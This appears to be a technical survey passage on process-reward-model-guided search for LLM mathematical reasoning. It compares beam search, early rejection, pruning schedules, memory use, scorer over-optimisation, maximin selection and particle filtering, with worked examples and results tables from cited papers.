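Suppose K and M are both 4 and each step has 100 tokens. One round generates 16 candidates, or 1,600 tokens, and calls the scorer 16 times. It then discards 12 candidates and the 1,200 tokens in their newest steps. A 12-step solution takes 12 rounds, for a total of 19,200 tokens and 192 scorer calls.

Best-of-16 also generates 19,200 tokens for traces of this length, but it needs only 16 scorer calls because a PRM can score all the steps of a finished trace in one pass. Beam search generates just as many tokens, but after the first step it uses them only to continue the four highest-scoring prefixes.

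Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a scorer call usually takes much less compute than writing a step. But if the scorer rereads the whole prefix on each call, it would read 124,800 tokens in the example, 6.5 times as many as the generator wrote. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and a 3-billion-parameter generator, scoring would then take about 15 times as much arithmetic as generation. Storing the scorer's intermediate results for each surviving prefix reduces this to about 2.3 times.

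*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes best-of-N and greedy step selection as the two extremes of the same procedure. Suppose a search keeps K prefixes per round and samples M next steps from each, for a total of 16 candidates. If K is 16 and M is 1, the search is best-of-16, because all 16 traces run to the end and the scores matter only for the final choice. If K is 1 and M is 16, the search writes 16 versions of the next step and keeps one. A viable prefix then has to rank first in every round to survive, whereas with K = 4 it only has to rank in the top four.

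Published settings cover most of this range. Gan and colleagues kept 4 prefixes and tried 4, 8 and 12 continuations of each. *From Correctness to Utility* kept 4, 2 or 1 prefixes with 4 candidates per round, and 50, 25 or 10 with 100.

Beam search can improve accuracy enough to justify its extra scorer calls. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), beam search that kept four prefixes solved 51.8% of MATH problems, compared with 42.4% for best-of-64 and 44.6% for a majority vote over 64 solutions. Beam search and best-of-64 each used 64 scorer calls, but the comparison didn't equalise the number of generated tokens.

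The gains are less reliable on open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a judge model to score partial responses to such questions from 0 to 100. Larger search budgets helped in every setting, and beam search usually beat a single direct response. But with one 8-billion-parameter generator, beam search did worse than the direct response on science questions, particularly at small budgets.

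### Rejecting a step before it is finished

Ordinary beam search completes the step for all 16 candidates before scoring them and discarding 12. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, instead score each candidate after the first τ tokens of the step. The search drops the lowest-scoring three quarters, lets the others finish the step, and then samples four continuations from each. The early score replaces the one at the end of the step, so the search still prunes once per step.

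If a step has L tokens, the share of the usual tokens that the generator still has to write is

$$\frac{\tau}{L} + \frac{1}{M}\left(1-\frac{\tau}{L}\right).$$

With 200-token steps, τ = 64 and M = 4, the search generates 49% as many tokens as the ordinary search. The 16 candidates use 1,024 tokens before the cut and the four survivors use another 544, for a total of 1,568 compared with 3,200.

The method also uses two batch sizes, a large one for the fragments and a smaller one to finish the survivors. A generator keeps a *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. The size of this cache limits how many candidates a graphics processor can extend at once. If the processor has room for 3,200 new tokens, it can run 50 candidates to a cut at 64 tokens, but only 16 to the end of a 200-token step. Cheshmi and colleagues report savings in arithmetic operations,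 but don't measure the memory needed to store the scorer's intermediate results.

They tested early rejection on problems from MATH-500, SAT-MATH and AIME 2024, using two 3-billion-parameter generators, PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 4 to 64 candidates per round. They report that with the 7-billion-parameter PRM, early rejection reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows accuracy on SAT-MATH with 16 candidates per round, and its last column shows the factor by which early rejection with 64-token fragments reduced computation.

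| Generator | PRM | Full step | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | Saving at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7B | 39.6% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 39.1% | 3.6× |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 42.6% | 39.7% | 41.9% | 37.2% | 2.2× |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7B | 46.3% | 45.6% | 48.5% | 50.9% | 4.7× |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 44.5% | 45.2% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 1.6× |

Early rejection lowered Llama's accuracy in every case shown. The loss can be larger with four candidates per round, where only one prefix survives. Accuracy in this setting fell from 37.1% to 30.8% with the 7-billion-parameter PRM and 32-token fragments.

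Qwen usually did better with early rejection, which is surprising because a fragment contains less evidence than a full step. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that rejecting weak candidates early makes room for new ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary search keeps the same number of prefixes. Perhaps comparing fragments of equal length removes a bias in the scorer towards shorter or longer steps.

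The savings also don't follow the formula, which implies that longer fragments require more computation. In every configuration, 128-token fragments used less computation than 32-token ones. The researchers attribute this to better selection, because weak candidates that survive pruning tend to have long continuations. A builder therefore can't predict the saving from τ and L alone.

### What the guarantee assumes

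Cheshmi and colleagues also derive a bound on the risk of rejecting the best candidate. Let D be the smallest gap between the expected early score of the candidate that would finish best and that of any rival, and let s measure the noise in the scores. With N candidates,

$$\Pr(\text{best candidate rejected}) \le (N-1)\,e^{-D^2/(4s^2)}.$$

For N = 16, the risk of pruning the best candidate is at most 0.2% per round when the gap is six times the noise, and at most 27% when it is four times the noise. When the gap is less than about 3.3 times the noise, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The real risk may be much lower than the bound, which counts every case where a rival outscores the best candidate, even though the search keeps the top quarter.

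The bound doesn't contain the fragment length τ, so the risk falls exponentially with length, as Cheshmi and colleagues describe, only if D²/s² grows in proportion to τ. That would happen if each token added an independent piece of evidence. A PRM doesn't build its score this way, so developers would have to measure how the gap and noise change with length.

A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the expected early scores rank the candidates in the same order as the expected final scores. Whether they do is most of what someone designing a search system wants to know. If a good step typically opens with an unpromising remark, its expected early score is too low, and reducing the noise only makes the search reject it more consistently.

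*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) proves that a similar assumption is necessary for beam search that ranks prefixes by the generator's own probabilities. The assumption is that the best path has a higher average log-probability than any rival at every length. The paper constructs a case that violates this assumption, in which a search that keeps one prefix loses the best path at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The theorem doesn't cover PRMs, but it illustrates why more sampling can't fix a ranking that is wrong on average.

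To decide how long a fragment should be, Cheshmi and colleagues use a toy model in which a score is the sum of independent token scores. The correlation between the early and final scores is then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau/L},$$

so a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the text. In their measurements, however, the correlation was already about 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64. The toy model gives 0.78 at 32 tokens only if the full step has about 53 tokens, and a step that short has no 64-token fragment. For a 512-token step, it predicts a correlation of just 0.25 at 32 tokens. The researchers say that the data follow the square-root trend, but the correlation evidently rises much faster than the model allows.

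One likely reason is that the PRM receives the same problem and earlier steps both times. If those steps already look good or bad, both scores will reflect that, even if the new fragment contributes almost nothing. This would raise the correlation across different prefixes without helping the search choose between four continuations of the same prefix. A better test would measure the correlation within each group of continuations.

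Even a perfect correlation between the early and end-of-step scores would only show that early rejection closely imitates ordinary beam search. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives low scores to every solution that uses complex numbers, both after 32 tokens and at the end of the step. Early rejection would then discard the same good solutions as the ordinary search. Accuracy depends on whether the search keeps prefixes that lead to the right answer, which the correlation doesn't measure. To test that, a builder needs to complete some of the rejected fragments and count how many reach the right answer.

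Scoring unfinished steps is also an unusual use of a PRM. A fragment that stops mid-equation may look unlike the complete steps the PRM was trained to score.

### Pruning once, near the start

A search can also prune only once. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models that reason at length write 64 openings of 512 tokens each. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored the openings, the generator finished the 16 highest-scoring ones, and a majority vote chose the answer. The PRM did not have to process a full trace, which is useful because many open PRMs accept only about 4,000 tokens.

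Voting over 16 selected traces did about as well as voting over all 64, on average across three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Generator | 64 full traces | Best 16 of 64 openings | Share of tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2% | 41.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2% | 70.1% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 28% |
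| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6% | 57.9% | 29% |

Nearly all the remaining tokens come from the traces that the generator finishes. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B used 766,000 tokens per question for 64 traces. Finishing only 16 of them takes about a quarter of that, or 191,000 tokens, and the 48 discarded openings add 25,000, for a total of 216,000.

The argument for pruning so early is that the first part of a trace strongly influences the rest. Liao and colleagues cut traces at the first "Alternatively", a word that often introduces a new approach, and forced the model to answer from the opening alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full trace was 40% lower on average. In another test, they started a model's reasoning with a nearly complete solution in which they had changed only the result. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5%, but this test mainly measures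 how readily the model accepts a stated result, and ordinary openings don't contain one.

Stronger models may depend less on a good opening. The same paper includes a benchmark of 53 problems with flawed openings that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy when they continued from the flawed opening, but Qwen3-235B, the most accurate, lost none.

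The agreement between the two votes is also weak evidence that the PRM chose well. Each extra trace improves a majority vote less, so 16 random traces might do nearly as well as 64. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 72-billion-parameter one or an outcome model made little difference, which could mean that all three score openings well or that the selection matters little.

Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*. They paused 64 traces after 2,048 tokens, kept eight, and compared the average accuracy of those eight with that of all 64. Random pruning would leave the average unchanged. A separate trained judge (their category for Liao and colleagues' method) raised the average in only 8 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20B on one competition, it lowered the average from 48.1% to 45.4%.

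The paper's own method, STOP, raised the average in all 20 of its comparisons. It adds a few learned tokens to the end of each prefix, and a small trained module reads the generator's KV cache through them to predict the chance of success. Training uses soft labels from 32 rollouts per prefix. Access to the generator's internal state probably helps, but training on exactly this task, which ordinary PRMs don't get, may help too.

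### When to prune and how much to keep

The opening has to be long enough to judge. Liao and colleagues found that 256 tokens gave worse results than 512. Bi and colleagues found that a search can afford to keep a smaller share of its prefixes when the prefixes are longer or the token budget is larger. They fitted the rule

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 11{,}700 \cdot \frac{C^{0.46}\, P^{0.40}}{T^{4.55}},$$

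where γ is the share to keep, C the token budget, P the prefix length and T the typical length of a trace, all in units of 1,024 tokens. For traces of about 8,650 tokens, prefixes of 2,048 and a budget of 158,000, they recommend keeping about 10%. For traces of about 12,000 tokens, prefixes of 3,000 and a budget of 275,000, the figure is about 30%.

This rule needs checking before anyone uses it on other models or benchmarks. The researchers fitted it to one 1.5-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, so the exponent for trace length rests on very little data. Taken literally, the rule multiplies the share to keep by 23 when the trace length doubles.

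A search that prunes repeatedly also needs a scoring interval. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of a PRM's score changes over two steps were below 1% of its score range, so they scored only every g steps. After each selection, each of the K surviving prefixes grows by g − 1 steps without branching, then branches into M candidates for the next selection. For a solution of L steps, the search generates K(g − 1 + M)L/g steps and makes KML/g scorer calls. The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, with K = M = 4 and L = 12.

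| Scoring interval g | Steps generated | Scorer calls | Pruning decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 192 | 12 |
| 2 | 120 | 96 | 6 |
| 3 | 96 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 84 | 48 | 3 |

Fewer pruning decisions also mean fewer chances of a false prune. In the earlier example of a lone viable prefix in a 150-step trace, pruning after every ten steps instead of every step raises its chance of survival from 22% to 86%. But a prefix can go wrong just after a check and continue for several steps before the next one.

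The best scoring interval depended on the generator. A strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved about 88% of MATH-500 problems when the PRM scored every three steps. Scoring every step took about four times the computation, and the model solved 87.5%. A weaker 3-billion-parameter general model did best on MATH-500 when the PRM scored every step. Scoring every step was also often the safer choice when the compute budget was very small.

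Chen and colleagues compared ways to use the computation saved by scoring less often. At large budgets, a 7-billion-parameter PRM applied every two steps beat a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM applied every step, but it did worse at small budgets. Sampling more continuations per prefix helped little. Keeping more prefixes makes it less likely that a bad score will eliminate a viable one, but *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives a threshold, set by the noise in the scorer, beyond which additional candidates make the results worse.

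A larger scorer can account for most of the computation in a search. In one of Cheshmi and colleagues' ordinary beam searches with Qwen, the 7-billion-parameter PRM accounted for 84% of the arithmetic, while the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM accounted for 30%. The smaller PRM was often as accurate or better, but the two were trained on different data, so size alone may not explain the result. *KV-PRM* (2026) also found diminishing returns from enlarging a text-reading scorer from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its alternative scorer reads the generator's KV cache instead of processing the text again, which reduced the memory needed per sequence by a factor of up to 34.

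### Memory held by live branches

Every surviving prefix takes up memory until it finishes or the search discards it. Prefixes with a common beginning can share that part of the KV cache. Four prefixes of 1,000 tokens take up 4,000 tokens of cache if stored separately, but only 1,600 if they share their first 800.

As a result, two searches that generate the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. In *ETS*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several search methods with 256 candidates per round. Beam search and REBASE, which gives higher-scoring prefixes more continuations, used similar amounts of arithmetic and made similar numbers of model calls. REBASE took much longer because its prefixes shared less text, which made its cache larger. When the cache no longer fits in memory, the system has to process the candidates in smaller groups or delete parts of the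 cache and recompute them.

Beam search runs faster partly because its surviving prefixes tend to descend from just a few early ones. As a result, a search that keeps 16 prefixes may be exploring only two or three approaches. Hooper and colleagues found that this lack of diversity lowered accuracy even in wide searches. If the scorer misjudged a beginning that all the survivors share, they all contain the same error.

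The ETS method chooses all the surviving prefixes together. It rewards high scores and differences in meaning, and penalises the number of separate steps stored in the cache. It therefore tends to keep only one of two prefixes with nearly the same meaning, but can still keep one that takes a different approach. Compared with REBASE, ETS reduced the average cache size by a factor of 1.8 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.4, with little loss of accuracy.

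Independent traces share only the problem, so memory can also determine when to prune them. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden States as Early Signals* that traces in a 64-trace vote spent about 40% of their time waiting for memory. Their method, STEP, runs all the traces until memory is full, then deletes the one with the lowest average step score. The scorer is a small network that reads the generator's internal activations at the end of each step, so it adds very little computation.

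With an 8-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2025, STEP took 891 seconds per problem, compared with 2,259 for the ordinary vote, and was slightly more accurate (85.0% against 83.3%). A competing method that stops traces when the generator's confidence is low used fewer tokens than STEP (916,000 against 990,000) but took 1,475 seconds. A builder who cares about response time is therefore better off measuring it directly than counting tokens.

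Deleting traces can also leave the processor underused. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) observes that the number of active traces keeps falling unless deleted traces are replaced. Its method replaces them with new branches from high-scoring prefixes. On one competition problem with 256 traces, ordinary parallel sampling ran out of cache memory and took about three times as long as it otherwise would have, while this method took about 1.1 times as long. The new branches inherit any mistake in their starting prefix, and the paper warns that committing too heavily to one prefix easily produces confident wrong answers.

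## When search selects the scorer's mistakes

A PRM is usually trained on traces that a generator wrote without guidance. During a search it scores different text, because each round's candidates continue the prefixes it scored highly in the round before. A prefix can score highly because it is good or because the PRM overrated it, and keeping the highest-scoring prefixes favours both kinds. Many later candidates then begin with an overrated prefix, and the PRM is likely to repeat its mistake when it scores them.

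If this happens often enough, widening the search keeps raising scores while the share of right answers stalls or falls. This is called *over-optimisation*. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, when search produced answers that scored well but were wrong. They also found that guidance helped most on moderately difficult problems.

### How a wider search can lose a good prefix

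Suppose one candidate is viable, meaning that the generator can still reach the right answer from it, and its score is exactly 1. Its rivals are hopeless and have a true score of 0, but the scorer adds a random error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rival outranks the viable prefix if its error exceeds two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. With n rivals, the chance that at least one does so is

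$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^n.$$

| Rivals | Average score of the best rival | At least one outranks the viable prefix | At least four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 29% | 0.03% |
| 63 | 1.17 | 77% | 5.5% |

The highest score among the rivals rises with the number of rivals, even though all of them are equally worthless. A search that keeps four prefixes is much less likely to lose the viable prefix than a search that keeps only one, because four rivals have to outscore it in the same round. But a 5.5% risk of losing it in each round still adds up to about a 50% risk over 12 rounds.

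This example exaggerates the harm of widening because it holds the number of viable prefixes fixed, while a generator that samples four times as many continuations will usually produce more good ones. Suppose one candidate in 16 is viable and all scores, including those of viable prefixes, are equally noisy. The chance that a hopeless prefix ranks first then falls from about 40% with 16 candidates to about 20% with 64. If only one of the 64 is viable, the chance rises to 62%. Widening is therefore dangerous mainly on problems where good steps are so rare that extra samples add almost no viable prefixes.

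*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* derives its limit on the number of candidates from nearly the same model. If Δ is the gap in true quality and σ the noise, the largest useful pool is

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

or about 8 candidates in the example above. The formula marks the point where the best rival's average score overtakes the viable prefix's. It relies on an approximation that is poor for small pools, and an exact calculation puts that point near 28 candidates. Passing it also doesn't make the search worse than no search. When all the scores are equally noisy and one candidate in 64 is viable, picking the top score finds it 38% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random pick.

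Random errors of equal size can make a score nearly useless, but they can't make it worse than choosing at random from the same candidates. If guided search does worse than unguided sampling, the scorer's errors are probably systematic. In a possible example from the same paper, keeping four prefixes based on the generator's own confidence lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for another, although these figures are noisy. Using a PRM in the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single unguided sample for all three models tested. Those gains were largest at the widest setting, 16 candidates per round, so the experiment never reached the predicted limit for a PRM.

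A wide beam also gives less protection when errors are systematic. Suppose the 15 rivals descend from one overrated prefix and share a single error. All 15 then outrank the viable prefix 2.3% of the time, and keeping four prefixes doesn't help. With independent errors, the risk of losing the viable prefix from a beam of four was 0.03%.

### Guided search against independent samples

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares several kinds of search with best-of-8 selection on 23 mathematics datasets. It uses one generator and one scorer, both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

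| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of 8 traces is right | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, last step score | 72.7% |
| Best-of-8, lowest step score | 72.2% |
| Best-of-8, mean step score | 72.1% |
| Best-of-8, product of step scores | 72.0% |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over 8 traces | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
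| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-of-8, highest step score | 68.8% |
| Best-of-8, sum of step scores | 67.6% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The gap between the best beam search and the best version of best-of-8 is not statistically significant (p = 0.19), so the experiment doesn't show that search lowers accuracy. But the search generated considerably more tokens for no measurable benefit. Sampling 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help the greedy search either. At least one of the generator's eight traces was right on 79.8% of problems, but the scorer often failed to rank a correct one first.

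The last score, minimum, mean and product performed too similarly to rank as rules for combining step scores. The sum and the maximum were clearly worse. Summing favors traces with more steps, and taking the maximum ignores every step except the highest-scoring one. Greedy best-first search did worst by far. It extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, so it can leave a bad branch when another prefix scores higher, but it stops at the first finished trace without comparing it with any other.

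Cinquin and colleagues write that the PRM's reliability "degrades with reasoning depth", where depth is the distance from the end of the trace. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a trace and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The early scores, which a search uses for its first pruning decisions, are therefore less reliable than the late ones.

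Part of this decline is unavoidable, because early in a trace the outcome still depends partly on chance. If half of the prefixes have a value of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, a scorer that predicted these values exactly would correlate with correctness at only 0.41. A correlation of 0.37 therefore doesn't by itself prove that the scorer is bad. The comparison between datasets is better evidence of a fault, because over most of the trace the correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems resemble the PRM's training data, than on the other datasets.

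Search can fall behind independent sampling as the number of traces grows. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search and independent sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one returned trace is right. With a single trace on GSM8K, PRM guidance raised coverage by more than 20 points. By 16 traces, independent sampling had overtaken beam search.

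On MATH, the reversal was largest on the harder problems. The table shows the coverage of PRM-guided search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for one of the generators. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Traces returned | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

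The search did worse even though it used far more computation, sampling eight candidates per surviving prefix at every step. But the PRM was weak. It was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which Yu and colleagues found noisy and sometimes missing. Search with a value model trained on final answers trailed by less, 23.9 points at level 5.

Coverage is also higher with independent samples, because traces that share a beginning tend to fail together. Coverage is the right measure when software can check every answer, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests. Without such a check, a system has to choose one trace, so having a right answer somewhere in a large pool is less useful.

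To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the value-guided searches that failed. They completed the candidate prefixes with up to 16 rollouts each and called a prefix valid if any rollout reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the search had valid prefixes among its candidates at some step but discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator produced no valid prefix at some step.

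They then replaced the strict ranking with random sampling that favored higher-scoring prefixes. The search now kept at least one valid prefix more often in every setting, by 1.6 points on GSM8K and by as much as 11.8 on harder problems unlike the training data. Some of the largest gains came from a setting where scores barely affected the choice. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a prefix scored 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn there than a prefix scored 0. The strict ranking was therefore hurting the search on hard problems, plausibly because the top-ranked prefixes were often variations on the same mistake.

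### Maximin selection

Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of the worked example. They assume that a score equals the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and an independent, normally distributed error, and that both the bias and the error shrink as the trace gets longer. Pick any cut-off. A greedy search chooses a hopeless prefix whenever all the viable ones score below the cut-off and at least one hopeless one scores above it, so the probability of this event is a lower bound on the failure rate:

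$$\Pr(\text{hopeless prefix chosen}) \ \ge\ \Phi(a)^{N^{*}}\left[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{N^{-}}\right].$$

Here N* and N⁻ are the numbers of viable and hopeless candidates, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a sets the cut-off, and γ is the largest gap between a viable and a hopeless candidate, divided by the noise. With one viable candidate and γ = 2, the bound at its best cut-off puts the failure rate at 20% or more with 15 hopeless candidates, and at 39% or more with 63. The exact rates are about 40% and 62%, so the bound is correct but loose.

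A second theorem also accounts for the chance that the generator writes no viable step. More samples reduce that chance, but they also produce more hopeless prefixes that the scorer may overrate. Both risks compound over the steps. Joo and Klabjan describe hopeless prefixes as more likely to get inflated scores as reasoning gets deeper, but under their assumptions the noise in each score falls with depth, while the number of opportunities for an error to end the search grows.

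Applying the theorem also requires a practical definition of "hopeless". Strictly, a prefix is viable if any continuation reaches the right answer, and a generator can in principle repair almost any mistake. It therefore makes more sense to call a prefix hopeless when its value is very low. The theorem also gives no comparison with best-of-N, which uses the same imperfect scorer to choose among finished traces.

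Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin selection*, drops the assumption that errors are independent. It assumes instead that similar prefixes have similar errors, and chooses the set S of survivors that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S} K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a prefix's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1, computed from the PRM's internal representation of each. The second term is the largest total error that the set could contain if B limits the size of the scorer's errors. The method therefore maximises the worst-case total quality, which gives it its name.

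Suppose the search can keep two of three prefixes, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are nearly the same argument, with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With B = 0.3, the first two get 1.78 − 0.3√3.8 = 1.20, while the first and third get 1.70 − 0.3√2.2 = 1.26, so maximin keeps the first and third. With B = 0.1, it would keep the first two, as beam search does.

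The best B depends on how wrong the scorer is, which nobody knows during a search. Joo and Klabjan estimate this error from how much the step scores vary within a trace. The estimate is weak because a scorer that is consistently wrong about a whole trace may give its steps similar scores, and the penalty would then be small where it matters most.

They tested the method with two small generators and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It beat every alternative in ten of 16 settings and tied for best in four, and it added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 traces. They report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over PRM-guided beam search. Most of this comes from AIME, where going from 8.9% to 16.7% is an 88% relative improvement but only between two and three more problems solved out of 30. Averaging the relative gains in their results table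 gives 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and the budget.

Plain averages over the four benchmarks give a clearer picture.

| Generator | Traces | Best-of-N | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 48.7% | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 49.9% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 40.4% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 41.1% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

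Ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-N in three of the four rows. Maximin beat both in every row, but its lead over best-of-N was less than one point in three of them. It helped mainly by avoiding the losses caused by strict ranking.

The method seems to tolerate a noisy scorer better than beam search does. When Joo and Klabjan added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the step scores, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin lost 1.4%. The test used only 100 problems, and the added errors were independent, so it provides little evidence about how the method handles the shared errors it is designed for.

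### Resampling prefixes

Another remedy is to turn the lottery into the search procedure itself. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, adapted *particle filtering*, a statistical method for tracking something that can only be observed indirectly. The search extends N prefixes by one step each and gives each a weight $w_i$ based on its PRM score. It then draws N survivors with replacement, choosing prefix i with probability

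$$\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

A high-scoring prefix may be drawn several times, and a low-scoring one may be dropped, though not automatically. If copies of a prefix share a KV cache, generation takes about as much compute as writing N complete traces.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a budget of 64 traces and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. Split beam search runs several independent beam searches in parallel.

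| Generator | One trace | Best-of-64 | Split beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times fewer samples than split beam search for the same accuracy. They didn't run ordinary beam search, because earlier work had found the split version better at large budgets. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025), did include ordinary beam search. It tested two Qwen generators on 128 problems from each of four benchmarks. Particle filtering beat beam search in four of the eight comparisons,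 lost three and tied one.

Giannone and colleagues attribute the weak results to premature collapse. After 1,000 tokens, the PRM's scores were well above the real chances of success, and small differences between inflated scores can produce very unequal weights. Suppose a prefix with score r is weighted by the logarithm of its odds, so that its share of the draw is proportional to r/(1 − r). The second column gives the resulting shares for four prefixes.

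| Score | Share of the draw | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 88% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 11% |

One prefix takes nearly the whole draw, so the next round will be mostly copies of it. The *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, measures this concentration. It is 4 for four equal shares and 1.3 here.

The correction, called *entropic annealing*, divides every weight by a temperature before the draw:

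$$\text{temperature} = \frac{N}{\text{effective sample size}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps. At the start of the example the temperature is 4/1.3, or about 3.1, which produces the flatter shares in the last column. Giannone and colleagues apply the correction only in the first half of the search, and only when the effective sample size is at most half of N. Under those limits the temperature is never below 1, so the correction can flatten the draw but not sharpen it.

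The scale of the weights matters. If a builder exponentiates raw scores between 0 and 1 to get the weights, the best prefix is at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the worst, and the effective sample size can't fall below 79% of N. Such a search would never collapse in a single draw or trigger the correction, but it would make little use of the scorer.

On AIME, entropic filtering's advantage depended on the budget. Giannone and colleagues averaged results over budgets of 2 to 32 prefixes for two generators and two years of the exam. When the average gave more weight to large budgets, entropic filtering beat plain particle filtering in all four comparisons. When it gave more weight to small budgets, entropic filtering lost two of the four, although Giannone and colleagues describe its advantage as greatest at small budgets. They also note that flattening the draw can offset overconfidence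 but can't help when the scorer consistently gives the wrong prefixes higher scores.

They also tried looking one step ahead. The generator writes a provisional next step for each prefix, and the PRM scores it. The search then multiplies the prefix's weight by that score and discards the provisional step. This raised average accuracy on AIME in all four comparisons with small Qwen3 models, with gains of 0.6 to 2.2 points when all budgets were weighted equally. Each time the search looks ahead, the generator has to write one extra step per prefix.

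A search could also undo its mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small scoring errors add up when it can't. If a generator should write the letters *a* and *b* equally often, but its scorer overrates *a* by 10%, the guided generator writes *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters this bias is hard to notice, because it adds about 2 *a*'s against a standard deviation of 5. Over 10,000 letters it adds 238 against a standard deviation of 50, and the output almost never looks like a fair sample.

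VGB performs a random walk that adds or erases steps with probabilities that depend on the scores and the generator. For a broad class of scorer errors, the result provably doesn't get worse as the text gets longer. A scorer that recognises a mistake one step late can't help choose the step, but its score can still cause the walk to erase it. The experiments covered matching brackets, writing test cases for Python programs and several artificial tasks, so the method's value for long mathematical reasoning is still unknown.

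### When guidance is worth its cost

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) names computation and reward quality as the two main bottlenecks of tree search. It recommends using search selectively, and the results above give some idea of when to use it.

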